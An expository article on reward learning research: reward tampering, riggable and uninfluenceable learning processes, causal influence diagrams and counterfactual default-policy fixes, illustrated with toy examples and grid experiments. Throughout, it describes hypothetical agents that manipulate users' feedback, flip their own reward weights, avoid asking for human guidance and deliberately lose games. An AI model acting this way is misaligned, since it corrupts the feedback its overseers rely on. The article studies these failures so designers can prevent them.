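# Reward learning that an agent cannot bias, and the later argument for assistance games

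## How an agent can influence the reward it learns

In reward learning, a machine learning system (the "agent") infers its goal from human feedback, such as ratings, corrections, demonstrations or answers to questions, instead of following a goal that a programmer has specified in full. Software turns the feedback into a reward function, which assigns a number to states of the world or courses of events, and the agent chooses actions that make this number as large as possible. But the agent's actions can often affect the feedback too, so it may get a higher number by changing what people teach it than by doing what they want. Between about 2011 and 2020, several researchers designed agents that would have no incentive to do this.

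*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an automated personal assistant. To make it useful, its designers have it regularly ask the user how satisfied they are, and train it to make the expected answer as high as possible. The assistant can raise the answers by doing its job well, but also by slowly moving people towards giving high ratings, or towards tastes simple enough to fit a few rules. This can happen without anyone programming it in, even if the user answers every question honestly. Whether a system behaves this way depends on its capability as well as its incentives, and a weak system may be unable to. Uesato and colleagues worry that the same incentives will remain when systems become more capable.

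### The terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning, the standard framework for agents that maximize reward, treats the assistant's situation as a sequence of steps. At each step the agent takes an action and receives an observation. A history, h = a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₘoₘ, is the record of actions and observations so far. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing the next action, given the history. An environment is the corresponding rule for the rest of the world, giving the probability of each next observation once the agent has acted. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses these definitions and adds a prior, which is the probability the agent initially assigns to each environment it might be in. The agent does not know which one it is in, so it updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule as it receives observations. An optimal policy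 has the highest expected reward according to the agent's own probabilities.

The number that the agent receives need not match what anyone wants. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the intended reward function, which expresses the task the user has in mind, from the implemented reward function, the program or learned model that actually issues the reward. Their running example is a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds there and no rocks. At each step the agent receives

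reward = D × (diamonds in the goal area) + R × (rocks in the goal area),

and the intended setting is D = +1 and R = −1. The two weights, however, correspond to tiles on the same grid, and a weight flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands on its tile. The program also starts out wrong, rewarding rocks instead of diamonds, and gets its correction only if the agent walks over the tile where the user stands. An optimal agent of the ordinary kind sets both weights to +1 and then collects everything, rocks included.

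Partial observability is a further complication, because the agent, and often the reward program, receives information about only part of the state of the world. The assistant sees a rating but not the satisfaction behind it. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving. The car's reward function is intact but receives false input.

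They count both the flipped weights and the false position as reward tampering, meaning inappropriate influence by the agent on the process that produces its reward. Tampering can affect the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or the information it receives. Gaming a badly written reward function does not count as tampering. If the function gives a high score to a state that its designers never thought about, an agent can go there without tampering, and a guarantee against tampering does not prevent it.

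### Why the feedback becomes a target

Reward learning often happens in two stages. First, people give feedback and software fits a reward function to it. Then an agent optimizes that function, when it can no longer affect the feedback. Armstrong and colleagues consider an agent with a single "life" that learns its reward function and optimizes it at the same time. This agent's actions can affect the feedback people give later, and it chooses actions by their consequences. They mention an algorithm meant to ask a user for a secret password. Correct entries indirectly raise its reward, so it has an incentive to tell the user the password.

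It is less clear how far this applies to systems that alternate between gathering data and learning, as is common in practice. Everitt and colleagues model only systems that do both at once. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form, but leave the details to later work.

*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) illustrates the mechanism with a numerical example based on an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent is unsure whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and gives each goal a probability of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and each cake or death is worth one point under the matching goal. It can also ask for guidance first. Suppose it has worked out that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it becomes certain that cake is right, bakes one and scores 1. If it does not ask, it stays undecided, causes three deaths and expects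 to score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. It therefore does not ask. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, it would give up points to hear the same answer.

In general, and leaving past evidence aside, this agent values an action a at

Σ_w P(w | a) Σ_u P(u is correct | w) · u(w),

where w runs over possible worlds and u over candidate reward functions. The trouble comes from the middle term. How likely u is to be correct depends on the world, and the agent's action helps to determine the world, so a single action can change both the outcome and the standard that applies to it.

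Armstrong's remedy extends a property of Bayesian belief to goals. Someone who is about to receive evidence cannot expect it, on average, to move a probability up or down. Armstrong similarly requires that no action change the expected future probability of any u, and calls this conservation of expected ethics. This condition is too weak by itself. Suppose the agent will soon learn which of cake and death is easy (three units) and which is hard (one unit), and a reliable source is ready to tell it that the hard one is moral. The agent has no idea which goal this favours, so the condition holds. But it still does better by not listening, since it expects 1 point if it hears the message and 1.5 if it does not. Armstrong therefore requires the condition to hold given any further fact, such as "cake is easy".

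### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram needs only the pattern of cause and effect, not all the probabilities and payoffs that a calculation like this requires. It is a graph without loops whose nodes are the agent's decisions, chance events and rewards. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and any other arrow means that the first node can affect the second. The diagram is used to find instrumental goals, which are things the agent can bring about and that in turn raise its reward.

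Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, work through a system that recommends posts, which needs just three nodes:

- posts (decision) → user's opinion (chance event) → clicks (reward)
- posts → clicks

Influencing something can be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a directed path (one that follows the arrows) from a decision to a reward. The user's opinion lies on such a path, so the recommender may gain clicks by influencing it, for example with posts that stir up strong emotions, if emotional users click more predictably. The authors suggest instead rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. This removes the path through the user's opinion but still gives the system a reason to offer posts that the user would click on. It works only if the model predicts what the *original* user would have clicked. If the model's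 predictions reflected the effects of earlier posts, the system could again gain reward by influencing the user's opinion.

For diagrams with one decision, they prove that no rule based on the graph alone can be more precise than the path rule. By their definition, an agent has an incentive to influence X if expected reward would change were the agent's choice able to act on X separately from everything else it affects. If no path runs from the decision through X to a reward, there is no such incentive, whatever the numbers. If there is a path, some set of numbers would create the incentive, but the actual numbers may not, so a diagram can't prove that the incentive exists. For example, an arrow from opinions to clicks means only that opinions may affect clicks, and they could turn out to make no difference.

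The other rule for reading a diagram is that if every path from X to a reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions, the agent's only reason to influence X is to make it more informative. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) provides the basis for this rule, using the example of a program that reads a step count from a fitness tracker, recommends a calorie intake and has the user's fitness as its objective. The step count affects fitness only through the recommendation. Inflating the count would make the recommendation worse, while better tracker firmware would improve it. Physical activity, however, affects fitness directly, so a program that could change it could gain by doing so.

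For reward learning, this suggests that the designer should aim to put human feedback in the same position as the step count, so that the agent can benefit from it only as information. This helps, but it does not make the agent completely safe. As Everitt and colleagues point out in their work on tampering, an agent might forcefully interrogate its user to learn more about the user's preferences.

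An agent has an instrumental goal to influence events only if it can influence them and gains reward by doing so, so removing either condition removes the goal. The fitness-tracker paper applies this to a question-answering system that earns reward for correct predictions. If people trust the system and ask whether a company will go bankrupt within a week, it can make "yes" come true by scaring off investors. In 2017, Armstrong proposed tossing a coin for each question. On heads, people read the answer and the reward is always zero. On tails, nobody reads the answer, and the reward depends on whether it was right. The system therefore never has both the ability to influence events and a reward for doing so.

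This analysis depends on drawing the right arrows in the diagram. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst must know the causal relationships, that the method cannot compare the strength of two incentives, and that it does not work well when those relationships change over time. The analyst may also miss an arrow that no one thought of. In some versions of Super Mario, for example, a player can run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and a diagram drawn from the rules of the game would not show that route to the score.

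### How the work developed

Schmidhuber may have been the first to encounter the problem, in work that Everitt and colleagues cite from 2007. *Gödel Machines* describes a program that can change any part of its own code, including its reward function, but only if it first proves that the change is an improvement. Schmidhuber's solution was to evaluate simulated futures by the current reward function. The underlying technical report has a 2003 number, so the design is older than the usual citation.

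Dewey's *Learning what to value* (2011) moved the discussion to agents that learn their goals. As the web essay *Value learners & wireheading* explains his rule, the agent weighs each possible future by its probability and by the distribution over utility functions that would hold if that future came about. This rule has the same structure as the cake-or-death formula, and it again lets the agent influence the utility function it learns. Also in 2011, Ring and Orseau described the delusion box, which an agent can use to control its own inputs.

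Armstrong began a separate line of work in 2010 with a technical report on "utility indifference". His 2015 paper adapts the idea to design an agent that pursues one goal up to a transition and another afterwards, and that gains nothing by blocking or hastening the change. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, group the later methods by three aims. A designer may want a reward to depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to manipulate the event, may want the agent to act as if some event could never happen, or may want to switch the agent from one reward function to another without its preparing for the switch. Their example is a robot that hands out over-18 wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks to those who wear them. The robot gives everybody a wristband so that it can earn more reward at the bar. One fix is to add a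 corrective reward at the moment of transition that cancels whatever the robot stood to gain from extra wristbands, so that it gives them only to people who look old enough. The fix is fragile, because an agent that deleted the corrective reward would lose no expected reward. An indifferent agent also has no reason to help with being corrected, although it does not resist it.

Everitt and Hutter began analyzing agents that corrupt their own feedback in 2016. By 2018, Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg were preparing a paper on agents that manipulate their own learning. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, which they published in 2020, explains when a learning process is open to "rigging". Causal influence diagrams first appeared in this literature in 2019. In 2020, Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval, which trains an agent on feedback about an action other than the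 one it took.

The assistance game also dates from 2016, when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced it as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In this game, a human and an assistant share a reward function that only the human knows at first. The 2020 paper on rigging cites it among existing work on learning reward functions. The argument that assistance games avoid an incentive to deceive came later. That incentive arises in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce what human raters prefer.

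## Career advice: riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong's 2015 paper had a weaker and a stronger version of the requirement that actions must not shift the expected probability of any goal. Five years later, Armstrong and colleagues formally defined the two versions and worked out how much they differ. In their running example, a child who cannot choose between becoming a banker or a doctor asks one parent. The parent always gives a definite answer, and the child always accepts it. Rewards come more easily to bankers, so the child gets 10 for ending up with the banker's goal and 1 for the doctor's.

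The child follows the same rule in every version of the example. Whether the child can manipulate the result depends on what it expects each parent to say.

### A rule for learning a goal

The child is the agent, and its only action is to ask its mother (M) or its father (F). It hears "banker" (B) or "doctor" (D), so there are four complete histories: MB, MD, FB and FD. The banker's reward function, R_B, gives 10 to all four, and the doctor's, R_D, gives 1 to all four. The child's reward therefore depends only on which function it ends up with.

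A reward-function learning process, written ρ, gives the probability P(R | h, ρ) that R is the right reward function after each complete history h. For the child these probabilities are all one or zero:

- P(R_B | MB, ρ) = P(R_B | FB, ρ) = 1
- P(R_D | MD, ρ) = P(R_D | FD, ρ) = 1

This definition is very broad. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, a forum post that introduces the paper, Armstrong describes an agent that has to find out whether people prefer cake or death. It writes down whichever preference is easier to satisfy, then treats what it wrote as the truth. This also counts as a learning process, because the agent's history determines its reward function. Armstrong wanted to know what separates such an agent from one that learns something about the world, before asking whether an agent learns the right thing.

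As in the cake-or-death example, the agent scores each possible history by the reward function it would hold at the end, so the value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R(h).

The probabilities P(h | π) come from the agent's prior over environments. In the example, an environment is the pair of answers the parents would give, with the mother's first: BB, BD, DB or DD.

### Parents who always agree

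Suppose the child is sure that its parents agree but does not know on which career, so it gives BB and DD a probability of one half each. Whichever parent it asks, it learns from the answer which of the two worlds it lives in, and that world already determines its goal.

Armstrong and colleagues call a process like this uninfluenceable. By their Definition 2, ρ is uninfluenceable, given the agent's prior, if there is some rule η that assigns probabilities over reward functions to each environment μ, such that for every reward function R and complete history h

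P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | μ, η) · P(μ | h).

The right-hand side describes learning in two steps. The agent uses its history to judge which environment it is in, and then η tells it which reward function goes with that environment. Its actions affect what evidence it sees, but they can't change which environment it has been in all along. When the parents agree, η assigns R_B to BB and R_D to DD, and the formula gives back the child's rule exactly. (In an assistance game, the human's goal plays the part of the hidden fact.)

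An earlier forum post by Armstrong, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, expresses the same idea in terms of the world's initial state. All the agent's uncertainty about its reward function must come from uncertainty about that state.

### Parents who answer independently

Now suppose the child gives each of the four answer pairs a probability of one quarter. The mother says "banker" in BB and BD, so the chance of hearing it from her is one half. The father says "banker" in BB and DB, so the chance of hearing it from him is also one half. The child can't make "banker" more likely by choosing which parent to ask.

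To state this condition in general, Armstrong and colleagues average reward functions. The function ½R_B + ½R_D, for example, gives every history half of what R_B gives it plus half of what R_D gives it. The expected reward function after a complete history h is

e(h) = Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) · R.

Definition 3 calls ρ unriggable if, for every partial history h_m that the agent might have reached, the quantity

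Σ_h P(h | h_m, π) · e(h)

is the same for every policy π. In words, the reward function that the agent expects to end up with, on average, does not depend on what it does from now on. If it does depend on this, ρ is riggable.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Replacing P(R | h, ρ) with the formula in Definition 2 turns the sum into an average over environments that no longer involves the policy, with each environment weighted by its probability given h_m.

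The example of the child with independent parents shows that a learning process can be unriggable without being uninfluenceable. The child's expected reward function is ½R_B + ½R_D whether it asks either parent or tosses a coin to choose between them, so the process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues prove that it is not uninfluenceable by assuming that a suitable η exists and deriving a contradiction.

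- After MB, the worlds BB and BD are equally likely and R_B is certain. So ½[P(R_B | BB, η) + P(R_B | BD, η)] = 1. No probability exceeds 1, so both must equal 1, and η assigns R_B to the world BD.
- After FD, the worlds BD and DD are equally likely and R_D is certain. By the same reasoning, η assigns R_D to the world BD.

In BD the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and no fact about that world determines the child's goal until the child has chosen which parent to ask. No rule can assign both goals with certainty to the same world, so η does not exist.

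### Parents who are known to disagree

In the last version, the child is certain that the world is BD. If it asks its mother, it will become a banker, and if it asks its father, it will become a doctor. The expected reward function is R_B in the first case and R_D in the second, so the process is riggable. The child values asking its mother at 10 and asking its father at 1, so it asks its mother. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the child has nothing left to learn. It chooses its own reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

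| Prior | Expected reward function, asking mother | Expected reward function, asking father | Value of asking mother / father | Process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BB ½, DD ½ | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | 5.5 / 5.5 | uninfluenceable |
| all four ¼ | ½R_B + ½R_D | ½R_B + ½R_D | 5.5 / 5.5 | unriggable but influenceable |
| BD 1 | R_B | R_D | 10 / 1 | riggable |

These three priors are special cases of one pattern. Let p be the probability of BD and q the probability of DB. The mother is more likely than the father to say "banker" by p − q, and "banker" is worth 9 more than "doctor", so the child gains 9(p − q) by asking its mother instead of its father. The process is unriggable exactly when p = q. It is uninfluenceable only when both are zero, since any chance of disagreement leads to the contradiction above.

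A procedure can look like ordinary Bayesian learning and still be riggable. In Armstrong's example from *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, an agent starts with even odds on whether cake or death is the right goal, then updates on what the programmer says, which the agent may be able to influence.

### Learning as a fair game

An unriggable process has an expected reward function at every stage, not only at the end. After any partial history h_m, the average of the reward functions the agent might end up learning is the same whatever policy it follows next, so this average is a single function, e(h_m). For a riggable process, the average has no definite value until the agent's policy is specified.

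The function e then satisfies, for every action a,

e(h_m) = Σ_o P(o | h_m a) · e(h_m a o),

where o runs over the observations that might follow. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale: its expected next value equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is the usual example. It goes up and down, but the gambler can't expect it to go up on the next bet, whichever bet it is. The independent-parents child begins with ½R_B + ½R_D and moves to R_B or R_D, each with probability one half, and the average of those two is where it began.

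*Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates this with a coin that has landed out of sight. The agent should follow one reward function if the coin shows heads and another if it shows tails. If the agent looks, it becomes certain, with even chances of either result. If it does not look, it stays undecided. The average is the same in both cases, so the agent can control how much it learns but cannot bias the result. If it can also pick up the coin and set it to heads, it can shift the average, and the process is riggable.

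### What an unriggable agent can still do

The fair-game condition concerns only averages, so an agent can still exploit differences between individual cases. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent about to play chess, with a coin toss deciding its side. On heads it plays white, and its reward function gives 1 if white wins. On tails it plays black, and its reward function gives 1 if white does not win. Before the toss, the agent can either do nothing or swap the two reward functions while leaving the sides as they are.

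The process is unriggable because each reward function has a probability of one half whether or not the agent makes the swap, so the expected reward function does not change. But after the swap, the agent earns its reward by losing, and losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one. The agent therefore makes the swap and tries to lose, which no one who built a chess player would accept.

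The chess process is influenceable because the world does not determine the agent's goal. If the coin lands heads, the goal is for white to win if the agent doesn't make the swap, and for black to do well if it does. The agent can't change the probability of either goal, but it can choose which goal goes with which side of the board.

An agent might also bypass human guidance. In *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, Armstrong considers an agent that can either wait for a human to confirm the right reward function or choose one at random, with even odds either way. If the learning process accepts either outcome, an agent that benefits from acting sooner has reason to randomize. The process is uninfluenceable if it accepts only the human's answer.

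### Giving up reward for certain

Armstrong and colleagues return to the example of the child to show a stranger result that a riggable process allows. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", and they now add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, whichever reward function turns out to apply.

| | Asks mother | Asks father |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by R_B | 9 | 10 |
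| Scored by R_D | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both R_B and R_D. But if the child asks its mother, it will score the result by R_B and get 9, and if it asks its father, it will use R_D and get 1. So it asks its mother and incurs the penalty. If the parents' answers were uncertain, it would still do so whenever 9(p − q) exceeds 1, where p is the probability that the mother would say banker and the father doctor, and q is the probability of the reverse. This requires p to exceed q by more than about 11 percentage points.

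Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. A policy does so if there is another policy whose worst outcome is better than this policy's best outcome, according to every reward function the agent might learn. By their Proposition 6, an agent with an unriggable learning process never does this when it maximizes its value.

The proof sets a threshold for each reward function, between the bad policy's best outcome and the good policy's worst. Whichever function the agent learns, the good policy scores above its threshold and the bad policy scores below it. Because the process is unriggable, both policies lead to the same average reward function, and so to the same average threshold. The good policy's value is above this average and the bad policy's is below it, so an agent that maximizes value does not choose the bad policy. In the penalty example, the two policies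 lead to different reward functions with different thresholds, so the comparison fails.

This argument needs the thresholds to average in the same way as the reward functions do. With only two reward functions, as in the career example, they always can. The published proof takes it for granted in general, but it can fail with four. Suppose the agent takes one of two actions, and then a fair coin decides which reward function it learns:

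| Action and coin | Learns | R₁ | R₂ | R₃ | R₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| first action, heads | R₁ | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| first action, tails | R₂ | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| second action, heads | R₃ | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| second action, tails | R₄ | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |

The average of R₁ and R₂ is the same function as the average of R₃ and R₄, so the process is unriggable by Definition 3. All four functions score the first action higher, however the coin lands. But the agent expects a reward of 1 from the first action and 2 from the second, so it takes the second. The proposition holds if no action can change the probability of any single reward function. This condition is stricter than a constant average, and every uninfluenceable process meets it.

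Theorem 7 links riggability to sacrifice more closely. It concerns relabelling, which means exchanging the reward functions for others in a way that respects averages, while leaving the rest of the process alone. The theorem is that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling would make the agent sacrifice reward with certainty. The "only if" half, which is the warning about riggable processes, has a constructive proof. If a process is riggable, there is some point at which two actions, a and a′, lead to different average reward functions. One can then choose the labels so that these two averages pay as follows:

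| | After a | After a′ |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward function that a leads to | 1 | 2 |
| Average reward function that a′ leads to | −1 | 0 |

Every relabelled function gives a′ one point more than a. But the agent scores 1 for taking a, under the function it will then hold, and 0 for taking a′, under the other function, so it takes a. The same is true of the child with the penalty, where the numbers are 9, 10, 0 and 1. The "if" half relies on Proposition 6 and so has the same exception.

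A riggable agent will not necessarily hurt itself with the reward functions it actually has. Without the penalty, the child who expects BD loses nothing by either standard when it asks its mother. But the theorem shows that a riggable learning process cannot by itself guarantee that the agent won't throw reward away. That depends on the values in the reward functions, and designers turn to reward learning because they can't write those values down. In a small grid version of the career example, Armstrong and colleagues also found agents that refused to ask and agents that asked what they already knew.

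### From unriggable to uninfluenceable

Theorem 4 shows that unriggability and uninfluenceability are nearly equivalent, even though the chess agent example makes them seem far apart. For any unriggable process, we can construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every complete history. The construction may need a different and larger set of environments, but it doesn't change the agent's predictions about what it will observe. A policy's value depends only on those predictions and the expected reward functions, so the two processes lead to the same optimal behaviour.

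For the child with independent parents, the original four worlds are enough. The new rule, η′, assigns these reward functions:

- BB: 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D
- BD and DB: 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D
- DD: 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B

After the history MB, the child is in BB or BD with equal probability. Its expected reward function is

½(3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D) + ½(1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D) = R_B,

just as before. In numbers, the function for BB pays 15 − 0.5 = 14.5 and the function for BD pays 5 + 0.5 = 5.5, and their average is 10. After FD, the worlds BD and DD are equally likely. They pay 5.5 and 1.5 − 5 = −3.5, which average to 1.

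The odd fractions come from adding the shifts that both parents' answers would cause. The child starts from ½R_B + ½R_D, and hearing "banker" shifts this by ½R_B − ½R_D. In BB both parents would say "banker", so η′ adds the shift twice. In BD the two shifts cancel. The child hears only one parent, and the other parent's shift averages out to zero, so the child ends up with the same reward function as in the original process. The proof uses unriggability to ensure that the unheard shift averages out to zero.

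The theorem preserves expected value, but not what the rewards mean. In the world where both parents favour banking, the new rule's reward is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward, so success at medicine counts as a loss. Nobody in the story proposed that goal. Armstrong and colleagues offer another version that works equally well, with rewards of 2R_B in BB, 2R_D in DD, and zero in the two worlds where the parents disagree. When the parents disagree, nothing the child does matters under this version, whereas both careers count equally under the first. The two rules can't both describe what the parents want, but both lead to the same advice for the child.

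The larger set of environments can be just as artificial. In another version, both parents write down their answers, the child picks one parent, and then the child sees both answers. The child then knows exactly which of the four worlds it is in, so no averaging is possible and no rule on those four worlds will work. The theorem still applies, but only if we add twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what its parents have already written. Each of the sixteen environments gets a probability of 1/16, and the impossible ones offset one another so that the child's predictions are correct. The chess agent can likewise keep losing on purpose under an equivalent uninfluenceable process. That process has the right form, but the "facts" it learns about include facts about impossible environments like these.

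Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make a riggable process unriggable by adding a corrective reward function after each action, so that the average reward function stays what it would have been under some default policy. Suppose one action always leads to the reward function R, while another lets a fair coin choose between R and R′. If the first action is the default, the correction leaves R unchanged after that action, but after the second it replaces R with 3/2 R − 1/2 R′ and R′ with 1/2 R + 1/2 R′. These average to R, but the first penalizes what R′ was meant to reward.

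### What happens when the agent learns more

In 2021 Armstrong argued that the difference between the two properties also matters because a process that is unriggable but influenceable usually becomes riggable as soon as the agent gets more information. In the child's case, the process is unriggable only because BD and DB happen to be exactly equally likely, and almost any news about one parent will change that.

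Suppose the child finds its father's diary and learns that he will say "doctor". Only BD and DD remain, each with probability one half. Asking the father now leads to R_D for certain and is worth 1. Asking the mother still leads to either goal with equal probability and is worth 5.5. So the child avoids its father, and the process has become riggable without any change in the learning rule. If the child could have found the diary from the start, the process was never unriggable in that larger environment, because Definition 3 covers every partial history, including the one in which the child has just read the diary.

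Children whose parents always agree are not exposed to this, because they can learn from their father's diary what both parents will say. Armstrong makes the same point with a ghost that has its own opinion about the child's career. Once the child has chosen a parent, the ghost possesses that parent and answers. If the ghost is as likely to say "banker" as "doctor", the child will see each of the four histories exactly as often as with independent parents. But this process is uninfluenceable, even if the child finds the ghost's diary, because the ghost determines the answer whichever parent the child chooses.

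Armstrong concludes that a learning process is uninfluenceable if it is unriggable and remains so given extra information. This recovers the stronger requirement of his 2015 paper, which had to hold given any further fact. It also gives designers some reason not to rely on unriggability alone, because an agent that acts in the world will keep learning, and a balance between p and q is unlikely to last unless someone has built in a reason for it.

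### Two vocabularies

The main papers do not all use "uninfluenceable" in the same sense. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on tampering, credit the term to Armstrong and colleagues but explain it as a process whose expected output does not depend on the agent's actions, which is the property Armstrong and colleagues call unriggable. Taken literally, this explanation would include the chess agent. According to Armstrong and colleagues, the specific designs that Everitt and colleagues go on to propose do meet the stronger definition, so the error is mainly in the description.

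The frameworks fit together well, and Armstrong (2020) translated one into the other in *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms*. Everitt and Hutter's diagrams show the user's intended reward function separately, and data from the user carry information about it. In the career paper, the same information is part of the environment. Ryan Carey tentatively suggested in a comment that, in the language of medical trials, learning is uninfluenceable if the data have no effect on the reward function in any individual case, and unriggable if they have no effect on average.

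The child with independent parents fits Carey's suggestion. Switching from father to mother turns a future doctor into a future banker in BD, and a future banker into a future doctor in DB. Both effects are large, but they cancel exactly, much as a drug that helps half its patients and harms the other half can have no average effect.

### What an uninfluenceable process may learn

An uninfluenceable process learns about some fact that the agent can't change, but the definition doesn't specify which fact. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong imagines two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth, and an agent that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death. The agent could immediately ask a random guard and believe the answer. This is a sound learning process even though the guard may be lying, because the answer rules out half of the combinations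 of guard and preference.

A more careful procedure is to find out which guard is honest and ask that guard once certain, but this is riggable. Suppose the agent is nearly sure which guard is honest, expects to hear "cake", and would find death easier to deliver. It can stop investigating just short of certainty, so that it never has to accept the answer. If it is powerful enough, it can use the delay to take control of the honest guard and force the answer it wants. Most people would choose this procedure over the one that gets the wrong answer half the time, but only the latter passes the test.

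A reader of the post objected that the definition does not stop an agent from manipulating people. For example, a process could give probability one, after every history, to a reward function that counts how often the teacher smiles. No action can change which reward function the agent has, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the agent still has a strong incentive to give the teacher a drug that causes smiling. The objection is correct. The definition only stops the agent from influencing which reward function it learns, and a badly chosen reward function can still give it a reason to manipulate the teacher.

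The boundary between these two kinds of manipulation is partly a matter of description. For any learning process, Armstrong and colleagues define a single fixed reward function that scores each history by the average reward the learned functions would give it. For the child, this function gives 10 for hearing "banker" and 1 for hearing "doctor". A child that enjoyed hearing the word "banker" would act in the same way as one that was rigging its career advice. Armstrong and colleagues note that the combined function doesn't reveal whether the process behind it was riggable, so they assess the process and not the behaviour. In some cases the combined function may be what people want. Armstrong's *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins* gives the example of an agent that may operate on a patient only with consent and therefore tries to persuade the patient to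 agree.

An uninfluenceable process also requires its designers to settle a great deal in advance, because Armstrong and colleagues expect that any learning process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. If the rule is to ask a parent, the designers must define "ask" and "parent" precisely enough that nothing else will pass for either. Armstrong and colleagues leave that problem open. Their remedy for manipulation is to take an existing learning process, flaws included, and have the agent pursue the reward function it would have learned if it had followed a fixed default policy.

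## Learning the reward that would have been taught under a default policy

Suppose an agent has to find its reward function in an envelope. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions that its designers might give it:

- Maximize the reward that somebody wrote in this envelope an hour ago.
- Maximize the reward that somebody will write in this envelope in the next hour.
- Maximize the reward that people would have written in this envelope in the next hour if they had never switched you on.

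The agent's learning process is uninfluenceable if the envelope was filled an hour ago, because the agent can only find out what is in it. If the envelope has not been filled yet, the agent can write the message itself and choose whatever reward is easiest to earn. The agent loses this advantage when it is instructed to follow the message people would have written if it had never been switched on. It can still put its own message in the envelope, but it learns nothing from that message about what people would have written.

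### Building the counterfactual process

The same idea works for any learning process ρ. The designers choose a default policy π, and the right reward function becomes the one that ρ would have produced if the agent had followed π. For each environment μ, this gives

P(R | μ, η_π) = Σ_h P(h | π, μ) · P(R | h, ρ).

Here P(h | π, μ) is the probability that the default policy would lead to history h in environment μ, and P(R | h, ρ) comes from the original process. The sum does not include the agent's real actions. The agent uses its real history only to judge which environment it is in, so the new process is uninfluenceable by definition.

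If the default policy is for the child seeking career advice to ask the mother, the rule η_π assigns the banker's goal to the worlds BB and BD, and the doctor's goal to DB and DD. Under the original process, the goal in BD depended on which parent the child asked, but now it is fixed. The father's answer is only evidence about what the mother would say, which makes it conclusive if the parents always agree and uninformative if they answer independently.

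The construction also fixes the problem with the chess agent that swapped its reward functions so that it could lose on purpose. If the default is not to swap, heads means that the agent should win as white, whatever it did before the toss. But this works only if the model treats the result of the coin toss as an already settled fact about the environment. If the model has a single environment in which the coin is random, the default policy leads to each reward function half the time, so the agent gives each a probability of one half even after it has seen the coin. Since one reward is 1 exactly when the other is 0, the agent's expected reward is ½ however the game ends, and it has no reason to play well. The two models predict the same observations, so the designers can't rely on data to choose between them.

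### Experiments with the career grid

Armstrong and colleagues tested the construction on a grid four squares wide and three high. The agent starts in the middle row, with the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Money lies directly north and a stethoscope directly south. The money is worth 10 under the banker's reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor's, and every move subtracts 0.1 under both. The agent asks a parent by stepping onto that parent's square, and the first answer fixes its reward function. If it asks nobody, each reward function keeps a probability of one half.

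The standard agent uses this process unchanged. The counterfactual agent has a default policy of moving east three times, which takes it to the mother and then into a wall, where the episode ends. For this agent, the correct reward function is therefore the one the mother would name. Both agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each situation by trial and error. There were 36 situations, because the agent could be on any of twelve squares and hold any of three beliefs (sure of banking, sure of medicine or evenly split). Armstrong and colleagues ran the training 1000 times for each setup and took the mother's answer as correct when they compared the agents.

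| What the agent believes about the parents | What the standard agent does | Standard agent's own estimate | Standard agent's true reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mother will say banker, father doctor | asks the mother, takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| both will say doctor | takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| all four pairs of answers equally likely | asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
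| they agree, but on an unknown career | asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The standard agent walks over to ask the mother even when it knows she will say "banker", because its learning process makes banking certain only if her answer is part of the history. The walk brings its total to five moves. The counterfactual agent already knows what she would say, so it goes straight north.

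The standard agent's refusal to ask is more serious. If both parents will say "doctor", asking would leave it with a goal worth at most 1. If it doesn't ask, it keeps an even split between the possible goals, and it estimates its reward from the money at 5 minus the penalty for one move, or 4.9, even though it fails completely at the task.

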